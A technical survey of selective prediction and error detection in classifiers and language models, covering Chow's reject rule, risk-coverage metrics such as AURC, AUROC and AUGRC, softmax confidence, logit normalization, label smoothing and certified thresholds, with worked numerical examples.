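# Selective prediction by error detection: softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement and embedding distance

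## Selective prediction and how it is measured

In selective prediction, a system answers only when a score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. For example, a medical scan classifier can refer doubtful scans to a doctor, and a translation program can withhold a sentence that is probably wrong. Engineers have long called this classification with a reject option, and researchers who work on text call it selective generation. The score is a confidence score if high values mean trust and an uncertainty score if they mean doubt, and flipping the sign converts one into the other.

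Selective prediction relies on confidence scores that rank wrong outputs below right ones, so that a threshold removes mostly errors. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the threshold removes right and wrong answers alike. Error detection is the task of producing a good ranking. Researchers have tried four main sources for the score: the probability a model gives its own answer, disagreement among several models, the distance of an input from the training data, and a second model that learns from the first one's past mistakes.

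### Where the scores come from

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The one that Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses is typical: ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, which learned to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. For each photograph its last hidden layer produces a vector of 512 numbers, the embedding (papers on images often say "features"). A final layer turns the embedding into ten numbers z₁ to z₁₀, one per class, which are the logits. The softmax function then turns logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

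p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k. The simplest selective classifier answers only if that value, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is at least a threshold τ. The p_k are nonnegative and sum to 1, but they may not equal the true class probabilities.

A language model also computes a softmax, but it does so over its whole vocabulary for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The probability of a complete response, called the sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*). This product shrinks as the response gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty give 0.12, even though the model is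 equally sure at each step.

Perplexity adjusts for length by taking the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which for both of those responses gives 1/0.9, or 1.11. Higher perplexity means less confidence. Averaging can hide one uncertain token among many confident ones. A response with nineteen tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.1 has a perplexity of only 1.13, though the uncertain token may be the date or name that determines whether the answer is correct. Length can also confound evaluation, since longer answers may contain more mistakes. Agnimo and colleagues, who compare 46 uncertainty scores, therefore include token count as a baseline to test whether a score carries information beyond length.

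### Chow's rule

The classical method for setting the threshold goes back to Chow (1957), who treated machine recognition of printed characters as a decision theory problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In the simplest version, an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of d, and a correct answer has a loss of 0.

Take one input, and let p be the true probability that its most probable class is the right one. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. The cost of abstaining is d. Answering is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

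1 − p ≤ d, that is, when p ≥ 1 − d.

The decision on one input does not affect any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also minimizes the total expected loss. If the loss for abstaining is a fifth of the loss for an error (d = 0.2), the system should answer whenever p is at least 0.8. With two classes, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so abstaining never lowers the expected loss when d is 0.5 or more.

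The rule has a second property, which matters more for comparing scores. If the system must reject a fixed share of its inputs, rejecting those with the lowest p leaves the fewest errors, because swapping an accepted input for a rejected one would mean accepting an input at least as likely to be wrong. So p would be the best possible confidence score if it were available.

In practice, the true p is not available, and a classifier produces only an estimate of it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that the threshold rule is no longer optimal when the estimate replaces p. In their example, two classes overlap, and in the region of overlap the estimate is too high for one class and too low for the other. No single threshold on the estimates recovers the region that should be rejected under the true probabilities.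 To take a numerical case, a classifier might report 0.9 for a group of inputs on which it is right 70% of the time, and 0.7 for another group on which it is right 90% of the time. With d = 0.2, the system should reject the first group and accept the second. A threshold of 0.8 does the opposite, and no other threshold works, because any threshold low enough to accept the second group also accepts the first.

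Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, which solves the problem when the two groups belong to different classes. They tested the method on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England, with five land classes, such as sugar beets and bare soil. With two classifiers, it was more accurate than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor, because they chose the thresholds for both rules on the same test data they used for scoring, and five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a dataset better than one can. Separate thresholds also cannot correct a wrong order within a class. Research on confidence scores is mostly aimed at finding a better order.

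### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject its present vocabulary. For them a selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The first, f, is an ordinary classifier. The second, g, gives each input x a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the system answers on x; a threshold rule is the special case in which g takes only the values 0 and 1. Coverage is the average of g over the distribution of inputs, in other words the share of inputs on which the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs:

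coverage = E[g(X)], selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here Y is the true label and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. With this loss, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. The formula also works with other losses, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends keeping ℓ general because accuracy is often misleading when some classes are rare or when the task is to label every pixel of an image.

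With these two quantities, a user does not have to set a penalty for abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, contrast Chow's cost model with a model that maximizes coverage while keeping the selective risk within a fixed target, say 2%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an extreme target, an error rate of zero with certainty. They assumed noise-free data, meaning that some rule in the family classifies everything correctly. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all of those rules agree. Since the perfect rule is among them, the system cannot err where it answers. When the family is finite, the share of inputs the system must reject shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. When the family is infinite, this guarantee can fail. Even for linear classifiers, some distributions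 force the system to reject everything. The strategy uses disagreement between rules rather than a classifier's probabilities, and ensembles apply the same idea in practice.

Real data are noisy, and real scores make mistakes, so evaluation usually means sorting a test set by confidence and looking at what a threshold would keep. Take ten answers in order from the most to the least confident, with errors at ranks 4, 9 and 10. Accuracy on all ten is 0.7. Lowering the threshold step by step admits one answer after another:

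| Answers given | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Selective risk under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10–30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Selective risk does not fall steadily as coverage decreases. In an example with ten inputs, cutting coverage from 80% to 40% removes four correct answers and doubles the error rate among the rest, because of a single error near the top of the confidence ranking.

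The last column is a perfect ranking, with the three errors at the bottom. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give a formula for the accuracy of such a ranking, which forms an upper limit, or frontier. If a is the accuracy at full coverage and c is the coverage, the frontier is 1 for every c up to a, because the system can include only right answers. Beyond that point it must also include wrong ones, and the accuracy is a/c. With a = 0.7, the frontier stays at 1 until 70% coverage, then drops to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 at 80% and to 0.7 at full coverage. The frontier assumes that some score could in principle tell every right answer from every wrong one. No score can do this when the label is partly random. For example, if every input had the same 70% chance of a right answer, all rankings would be equally good and equally far from the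 frontier.

### Three ways to sum up a curve

Curves are awkward to compare across dozens of methods, so papers condense each one into a single number. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Gogulapati's version is the mean of the selective risks computed after the first answer, after the second and so on. For the ten answers, these sum to 1.407, so the AURC is 0.141. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.065, and a random order would average 0.3, the overall error rate.

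AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The errors at ranks 9 and 10 lie below all seven right answers, which gives 14 correctly ordered pairs. The error at rank 4 lies below only three right answers, which adds three more, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average. Some papers treat errors as the class to detect and use an uncertainty score, which gives the same AUROC.

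The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, is common in work on language models. Agnimo and colleagues define it on the curve of mean quality against the share of responses that the system keeps:

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

PRR is therefore 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. If quality means correctness and the area is again the mean over the ten steps, the areas in the example are 0.859 for the order being tested, 0.700 for a random order and 0.935 for a perfect one, which gives a PRR of 0.68. PRR has a practical advantage for text because it can use grades for partly right answers. Agnimo and colleagues, in one of their tasks, grade long responses by how many of the claims in them have support. PRR can be computed directly from these grades, but for AUROC they had to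 count every response graded below 0.5 as an error.

### Calibration is a different property

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Neither calibration nor the ability to distinguish errors from correct answers implies the other. For example, a classifier that is correct 70% of the time and assigns confidence 0.7 to every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

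Fixing calibration does not necessarily fix the order either. If the ten answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, their mean confidence is 0.945 against an accuracy of 0.70, so the model is badly overconfident. Subtracting 0.245 from each confidence lowers the mean to 0.70, which removes the miscalibration in this overall sense but does not change the order. A system that answers on 70% of inputs still accepts the same seven answers, one of them wrong, and only its threshold changes, from 0.93 to 0.685. AURC, AUROC and PRR are also unchanged. The same is true of any rescaling that strictly preserves order, as Rabanser and Papernot point out.

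The qualification "at a given coverage" matters because Chow's rule fixes the threshold, which then determines the coverage. With d = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. All ten raw confidences pass it, and the three errors give a total loss of 3. After the correction, only the first five pass, and the total loss is 2.5, with 1 from the error and 1.5 from the abstentions. Calibration can therefore reduce the loss for a user who sets the threshold by Chow's rule, even though it does not improve the ranking.

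Temperature scaling, the most popular correction, is a slight exception because it can change the order of different inputs. It divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. Suppose one photograph has a single serious rival class, one logit below the top, while another has nine rivals, each 3.3 below. At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.75. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.37, so the first photograph now ranks higher. In practice the effect seems to be small. When Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered the calibration error of three networks of different sizes but left their distance from the perfect-ranking frontier largely unchanged. Coarser corrections can harm the ranking. A method that replaces all confidences within a bin with one value creates ties, and the choice among tied answers is then random.

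### The dispute over summary numbers

Much of the literature reports AURC, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) credit to a 2018 paper by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, they say they think reporting it is a mistake.

A long-standing complaint about AURC is that it mixes the model's error rate with how well the confidence score ranks its errors. With a random order, AURC is about 0.1 for a model with 10% errors and about 0.3 for one with 30%, although neither score detects anything. The 2018 paper also proposed excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking (0.141 − 0.065 = 0.076 in the example), but this only partly removes the effect of the error rate. For a large test set and a model with accuracy a, a perfect ranking has an AURC of (1 − a) + a ln a, so a random order has an excess AURC of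 −a ln a. This is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, still a large difference between two equally useless scores.

AUROC does not measure accuracy, so it can fall even when a model makes fewer errors. If a better model corrects the two errors at ranks 9 and 10 and leaves everything else in place, it makes one error instead of three. The remaining error ranks below three correct answers and above six, so AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.33, because the corrected errors were the ones that were easy to detect. AURC improves to 0.110.

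Traub and colleagues raise a newer objection, that AURC weights individual errors unevenly. An error at rank r raises the selective risk from step r onward, and raises it most at early steps, where the denominator is small. In a list of ten, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to AURC, one at rank 4 adds 0.110, and one at rank 10 adds 0.010. This imbalance can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A makes two errors in ten, at ranks 1 and 10, and model B makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 7. A is more accurate (0.8 against 0.7) and has the higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.48), but B looks better on AURC because its score is lower (0.242 against 0.303).

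They propose to divide by all inputs and not only by the answered ones. The resulting quantity, the generalized risk, is the share of all inputs on which the system gives a wrong answer. After four answers in the original example it is 1/10, where the selective risk is 1/4. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, and for right-or-wrong answers it has a closed form:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

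The first term comes from bad ordering and the second from the error rate alone. With AUROC = 17/21 and a = 0.7, the terms are 0.040 and 0.045, so AUGRC is 0.085. At this accuracy, AUGRC would be 0.045 with perfect ordering and 0.15 with random ordering. AUGRC falls as accuracy or AUROC rises, so it puts models A and B in the expected order, with values of 0.100 and 0.155.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures, and the top three differed between the measures on five of the six. These differences held up when they resampled the test sets 500 times. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC, because a few of the other method's 446 errors were given its very highest confidence scores. Those few errors were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so they hardly reflect a flaw in the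 score.

That is a good argument against using AURC for every purpose, but some uses do call for weighting confident errors heavily. If a system will answer only the tenth of inputs it is most confident about, only errors in that tenth matter, so selective risk at 10% coverage is more informative than the area under any curve. Traub and colleagues accept that a partial area may suit applications where some coverages are irrelevant. AUGRC also still depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its confidence score, so a low value may come from a good classifier with a mediocre score.

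Later papers have not converged on it. Rabanser and Papernot report excess AURC, Gogulapati reports AURC and AUROC, and Agnimo and colleagues report AUROC and PRR. Papers can also use the same name for different quantities. Traub and colleagues note that the error-retention curves of Malinin and Gales correspond to generalized risk. PRR computed on such a curve reduces to 2 × AUROC − 1, which for the ten answers is 0.62 rather than 0.68. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they are based on the same curve, and an AURC means little without the model's accuracy.

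### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Papers often treat error detection together with out-of-distribution detection because the two tasks look so similar. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whether or not the model answers them correctly. Gogulapati observes that researchers developed and tested distance-based scores mostly for this purpose, which is a reason for care when someone recommends them for catching errors.

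A score that detects out-of-distribution inputs perfectly can be much worse at detecting errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 ordinary photographs and 30 of 100 blurred ones. A score that gives all the ordinary photographs one high value and all the blurred ones one low value has an AUROC of 1.0 for out-of-distribution detection, but only 0.66 for error detection on the same 200 pictures. Rejecting every blurred photograph would discard 70 correct answers and keep 10 wrong ones.

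How much detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors depends on the kind of shift, that is, on how the data in use differ from the training data. Noise, blur or bad compression may corrupt the inputs while the classes stay the same, and the classifier then gets some right and some wrong, as in the example. Inputs may also come from a new source, such as another hospital's scanners or a newspaper instead of an encyclopedia, and again many answers will be right. Finally, inputs may belong to classes that were absent from training. A classifier of cats and dogs has no right answer for a horse, so on such inputs the two tasks are the same.

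Distribution shift can hurt a selective system in two ways. It can worsen the ranking, so that more wrong answers are placed above right ones, or it can move the scores up or down without changing their order, so that an old threshold gives a different coverage and error rate. The measures in this section detect only the first problem, because they sweep over all thresholds. Rabanser and Papernot studied that problem using artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and cancer-detection images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the corruption grew more severe, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell further below the perfect-ranking frontier, even though the frontier also falls when a model loses accuracy.

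## Softmax confidence as an error detector: the 2016 baseline

The easiest confidence score to obtain is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because every classifier with a softmax output already produces it. In 2016 researchers had good reasons to distrust it, since it could be high even on meaningless inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its predictions had an average probability of 91%. But MSP can help detect errors even when it is inaccurate as a probability, as long as it is usually lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it was on every image and text task they tried, and MSP has since become the standard baseline for new error detectors.

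### The 2016 experiment

For each task, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an ordinary classifier, ran it on test examples, and recorded the MSP of each answer. They measured how well the MSP separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real errors, and recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm. AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

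AUPR depends on whether right or wrong answers are the positive class. To measure how well the detector finds errors, Hendrycks and Gimpel labelled wrong answers as positive and multiplied every score by −1. This leaves AUROC the same but changes AUPR a great deal, because a random detector's AUPR equals the share of positives. With 1.7% errors, a random detector has an AUPR of about 0.98 for finding right answers and 0.017 for finding wrong ones.

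| Task | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors (random detector) | Mean MSP on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.48 (0.017) | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 (0.21) | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.74 |
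| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.42 (0.073) | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.51 (0.037) | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.53 (0.13) | 0.69 |

Wrong answers on the digits had an average MSP of 0.86, which would suggest a safe prediction if read as a probability. MSP was still useful for ranking answers. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time, so most right answers must have had values even closer to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would have let most of the errors through.

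Hendrycks and Gimpel take these averages as a sign that softmax probabilities are a poor direct measure of confidence. The averages alone are weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.95 averages 0.95 on its errors. The noise images are better evidence, because no digit is the right answer for them.

The AUPR column also shows that when errors are rare, even a detector that ranks them well raises many false alarms. On the digits, the AUROC was 0.97, but on average about half of the flagged predictions were correct. This is still far better than a random detector, which would have 98% false alarms.

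Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test error detection on speech recognition, because the output is a sequence of speech sounds and a transcript can be slightly or badly wrong. They instead tested out-of-distribution detection, using Chinese speech and recordings mixed with noise from airports, streets, trains and similar places. MSP separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00, and Chinese speech from English, the training language, with an AUROC of 0.85. To get these figures, they had to leave out the "blank" symbol, which the recognizer predicts with high confidence at most time steps. The noise more than doubled the number of corrections a transcript needed, so low confidence went with worse transcripts overall. The test does not show whether MSP can pick out the worst transcripts among the noisy ones.

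### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a learned alternative, the abnormality module. They first trained a classifier together with a decoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation. They then froze both and trained a few more layers to tell clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. These layers use the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, which should be smaller for familiar inputs than for strange ones.

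The module clearly improved out-of-distribution detection. Average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.97 on speech and from 0.93 to 1.00 on digits, and the speech result held for real-world noises that were not in its training data. But Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test whether it could detect classification errors, and their speech figures suggest it might have detected them poorly. The speech classifier was wrong on 29.7% of clean examples and 30.4% of distorted ones. Rejecting every distorted example would therefore discard about seven right answers for every three wrong ones and hardly change the error rate.

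### Why MSP ranks errors, and which ones it misses

A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which a classifier's two highest logits are equal. On the boundary MSP is at most 0.5, and with two classes it depends only on the difference between the logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

Errors cluster near decision boundaries for two reasons. First, some classes overlap, as when a hastily written 4 looks like a 9, and even the best classifier is often wrong on such inputs. Second, the learned boundary is slightly off the best possible one, so inputs between the two boundaries get the wrong label, and these inputs are close to the learned boundary. MSP is low in both cases.

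The usual training method also helps. It minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct label. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of class k as the softmax probability p_k minus the true probability of class k. Training therefore pushes the softmax output toward the true probabilities, which Chow's rule requires.

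MSP misses errors that lie far from any decision boundary. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognize cows partly by the grass around them may label a dog on a lawn as a cow, with a large gap between the top logit and the rest. Unfamiliar inputs can even raise MSP. Because the last layer is linear, doubling the length of an embedding without changing its direction roughly doubles the logits, and the softmax turns the larger gaps between them into higher confidence.

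Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe a more general limit. One of their networks represents each image by an embedding of 768 numbers, which MSP reduces to a single number. Near any given image, only one direction in the embedding space changes MSP to a first approximation, so small moves in the other 767 dimensions leave it almost unchanged. To test whether those dimensions contain useful information about errors, Shin and Kim removed the main directions of variation from each embedding, measured how far the remainder lay from the remainders of training images in the predicted class, and combined that distance with MSP. Over 77 sets of altered or unusual images, the AUROC for error detection rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on that network and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weaker. The embeddings therefore contain some extra information about errors,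 but it adds little to MSP. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the distance also cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

### How temperature changes the order

Temperature scaling can reverse the confidence ranking of two inputs, as the earlier example of two photographs showed. Two inputs to a four-class classifier, with logits A = (0, −1, −20, −20) and B = (0, −2, −2, −2), illustrate the effect of lowering T. A has one class close behind the top class, while B has three that are further behind.

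| | MSP of A | MSP of B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.711 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.948 |

A leads at T = 1 and B leads at T = 0.5. The order flips at T = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, explain the effect by rewriting the formula. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest,

MSP at temperature T = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T) · (1 + Σ exp(−(z₂ − z_j)/T)))

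where the sum runs over the third class and below. As T falls, every class that trails the runner-up drops out of the sum, and only the gap between the top two logits still matters. That gap is 1 for A and 2 for B. With only two classes there is no sum to begin with, so temperature never changes the order.

Which order is better depends on whether the small probabilities are informative. The combined probability of B's three rivals is a good reason for doubt if all three are plausible, but it is noise if the network gives some probability to every class whatever the input.

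### The close relatives of MSP

Several other scores use the same logits and differ mainly in how they treat the lower classes:

- Entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, is an uncertainty score that counts all classes. For A it is 0.58 and for B 0.92, so it favours A, as MSP does at T = 1.
- The top-two margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities or the two highest logits. Both versions favour B.
- The Gini score is the sum of the squared probabilities, and it usually behaves much like MSP.
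- The maximum logit is z₁ itself, before the softmax. A and B tie on it at 0.

The maximum logit differs from the other scores because adding 5 to every logit of an input raises it by 5 but does not change the probabilities. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) recommends considering this magnitude when detecting inputs from unknown classes, since the softmax removes it. However, the raw maximum logit has performed poorly at detecting errors, as the next experiment shows.

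### Classifiers with a broken MSP

Cattelan and Silva compared these scores on 84 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier work had found that some of the most accurate of these networks were surprisingly bad at ranking their own errors. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC among them. It classifies 85.6% of images correctly, compared with 71.6% for the older VGG16, but its MSP is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

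The remedy that worked best does without the softmax. It subtracts the mean μ from the logits, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

score = max_k (z_k − μ) / (Σ_j |z_j − μ|^p)^(1/p)

The classifier's predictions stay the same, because the operation preserves the order of classes for each image. Only the order of images changes. Cattelan and Silva chose p by trying small whole numbers on 5,000 labelled images and tested the result on another 45,000, with ten random splits. The AUROC for error detection came out as follows:

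| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| Entropy | 0.689 | 0.856 |
| Top-two margin, probabilities | 0.799 | 0.860 |
| Top-two margin, logits | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Maximum logit | 0.635 | 0.788 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for calibration | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for lowest AURC | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Normalized maximum logit | 0.874 | 0.855 |

With plain MSP, the error rate of EfficientNet-V2-XL never fell below 5% at any threshold, and it rose again at low coverage because some of the most confident answers were wrong. After normalization, the same network reached a 2% error rate while answering on 55% of images. For VGG16, no score noticeably improved on MSP.

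EfficientNet-V2-XL is the extreme case, but 58 of the 84 networks gained more than a negligible amount. For the other 26, Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping MSP. When each network used the better of the two scores, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so an engineer no longer has to choose between an accurate network and one that ranks its errors well. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p nearly as well as possible.

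These results help explain why papers have disagreed about temperature scaling. Rabanser and Papernot saw little effect on their own networks, and they cite one earlier study which found that calibration can harm abstention and another which found that temperature scaling can improve it. In the table, a temperature chosen for calibration recovers less than half of what a temperature chosen for AURC recovers on EfficientNet-V2-XL, and neither makes a real difference on VGG16. The effect depends on what the engineer chooses the temperature for and on whether the network had a problem in the first place.

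### Underconfidence and label smoothing

Cattelan and Silva found that the networks whose maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked errors poorly were underconfident, not overconfident as they had expected. These networks spread probability over very unlikely classes, while networks that gave many answers an MSP above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked hundredth and lower together contributed about twice as much to the softmax sum as the second-ranked class. Normalizing the logits with a suitable p cut this to about 2% of the second-ranked class's contribution. A low temperature has much the same effect, which is why the two methods help the same networks.

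Xia and colleagues tested whether label smoothing, a training method that blurs the labels, makes softmax confidence a worse error detector. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a mixture in which 1 − α goes to the correct class and α is spread evenly over all K classes. Developers use it because it often improves accuracy. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch and varied only α. With more smoothing, confidence was worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. When they required an error rate of 1% among accepted predictions on ImageNet, every smoothed network had to reject nearly every image.

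This is odd at first sight, because smoothing lowers the target for every example in the same way and should leave the order alone. It would do so if the network fitted all its data equally well. Xia and colleagues show what happens otherwise. Let q be the true probability that the predicted class is correct. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds this term to the gradient of the top logit:

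α · (q − 1/K)

Training pushes the top logit down harder when q is larger, so among predictions with similar confidence, it lowers the top logits of reliable ones more than those of unreliable ones. As expected, wrong answers in the smoothed networks had higher top logits than right ones at the same MSP. According to Xia and colleagues, normalization uses this difference by lowering the score of answers whose top logit is high for their MSP. In networks without smoothing, right and wrong answers had similar top logits at the same MSP, and normalization helped little.

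Only label smoothing varied between the training runs, so this is good evidence that it can make MSP a poor error detector. It does not show that smoothing accounts for all 58 improvable networks. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, is another possible cause, and Xia and colleagues deliberately left it out of their main experiments.

### Do the repairs last?

The repair also worked on corrupted images, although Cattelan and Silva had chosen p on ordinary ImageNet photographs. At the second of five levels of corruption, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 81% to 59%. By abstaining on some images, the network could regain 81% accuracy while answering on 52% of them with MSP and 59% with the normalized logit.

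Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly looked beyond the logits for improvements. Rabanser and Papernot argue that better rankings require scores that draw on a network's features or on several models. Shin and Kim likewise expect no further improvement from the logits alone. On their shifted images, the 768-number network had an AUROC of 0.854 with MSP, 0.851 with the Gini score and 0.802 with the maximum logit. They also cite an earlier large evaluation in which no score of this kind consistently beat MSP.

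However, none of the 19 scores Shin and Kim compare is a normalized logit, which repaired most of Cattelan and Silva's networks. The omission matters most for EfficientNet-B4, which had the weakest MSP of the three networks Shin and Kim report in detail and gained the most from the added embedding distance. When Cattelan and Silva tested an EfficientNet-B4 on ordinary photographs, normalization alone removed about 45% of the excess AURC. Some of the gain that Shin and Kim attribute to the embedding might therefore be available from the logits.

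## A threshold with a certified error rate: image classifiers from 2017 to 2026

A confidence score ranks answers, but someone who wants at most 5% errors among the accepted answers must also choose a threshold. Picking the most permissive threshold that meets this limit on a fresh labelled sample tends to accept too many answers. In a finite sample, the measured error rate at some thresholds is below the true rate by chance, and this makes those thresholds more likely to be picked. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposed a method that accounts for chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

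### The 2017 algorithm

The user supplies a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate, an acceptable probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples that played no part in training. Researchers call these examples the calibration set, although their purpose here is to set a threshold and not to make probabilities match frequencies. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the examples by confidence.
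2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the n examples it accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate above that threshold.
4. If the bound is below the target, move the threshold down to accept more, and otherwise move it up. Halve the search range each time, stop after log₂ m rounds (rounded up), and return the last threshold with its bound.

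The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate among accepted inputs is b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer in n accepted examples is

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. This chance falls as b rises. The upper bound is the value of b at which it has fallen to a small level δ′, so any higher error rate would produce so few errors with a probability below δ′. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. For example, 2 errors in 100 accepted examples give an observed error rate of 2%, but the bound at 95% confidence (δ′ = 0.05) is 6.2%.

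Each bound is too low with probability at most δ′. When the algorithm tries several thresholds, the probability that at least one bound is too low is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. The Bonferroni correction therefore sets δ′ to δ divided by the number of thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv divide by the number of rounds, which is 15 for 25,000 examples.

Strictly speaking, 15 is too few. The proof sketch treats each visited threshold as fixed, but which thresholds the search visits depends partly on the labels, so the count should include every threshold the search could have reached. In later papers, the list of thresholds is fixed before the calibration labels are used, which avoids this problem.

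### The ImageNet result

Geifman and El-Yaniv split the ImageNet validation images into two halves of about 25,000, one for setting the threshold and one for testing it. They used MSP as the confidence score and set δ to 0.001, for 99.9% confidence in the bound. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. For a target error rate of 2%, ResNet-50 answered on 59.35% of the test images, and 1.89% of those answers were wrong. The older VGG-16 network answered on 53.5%. When only the top class counted, ResNet-50 answered on only 25.9% of images at the same target. The test error rate stayed below the reported bound in all 38 combinations of dataset, network, task and target in the paper.

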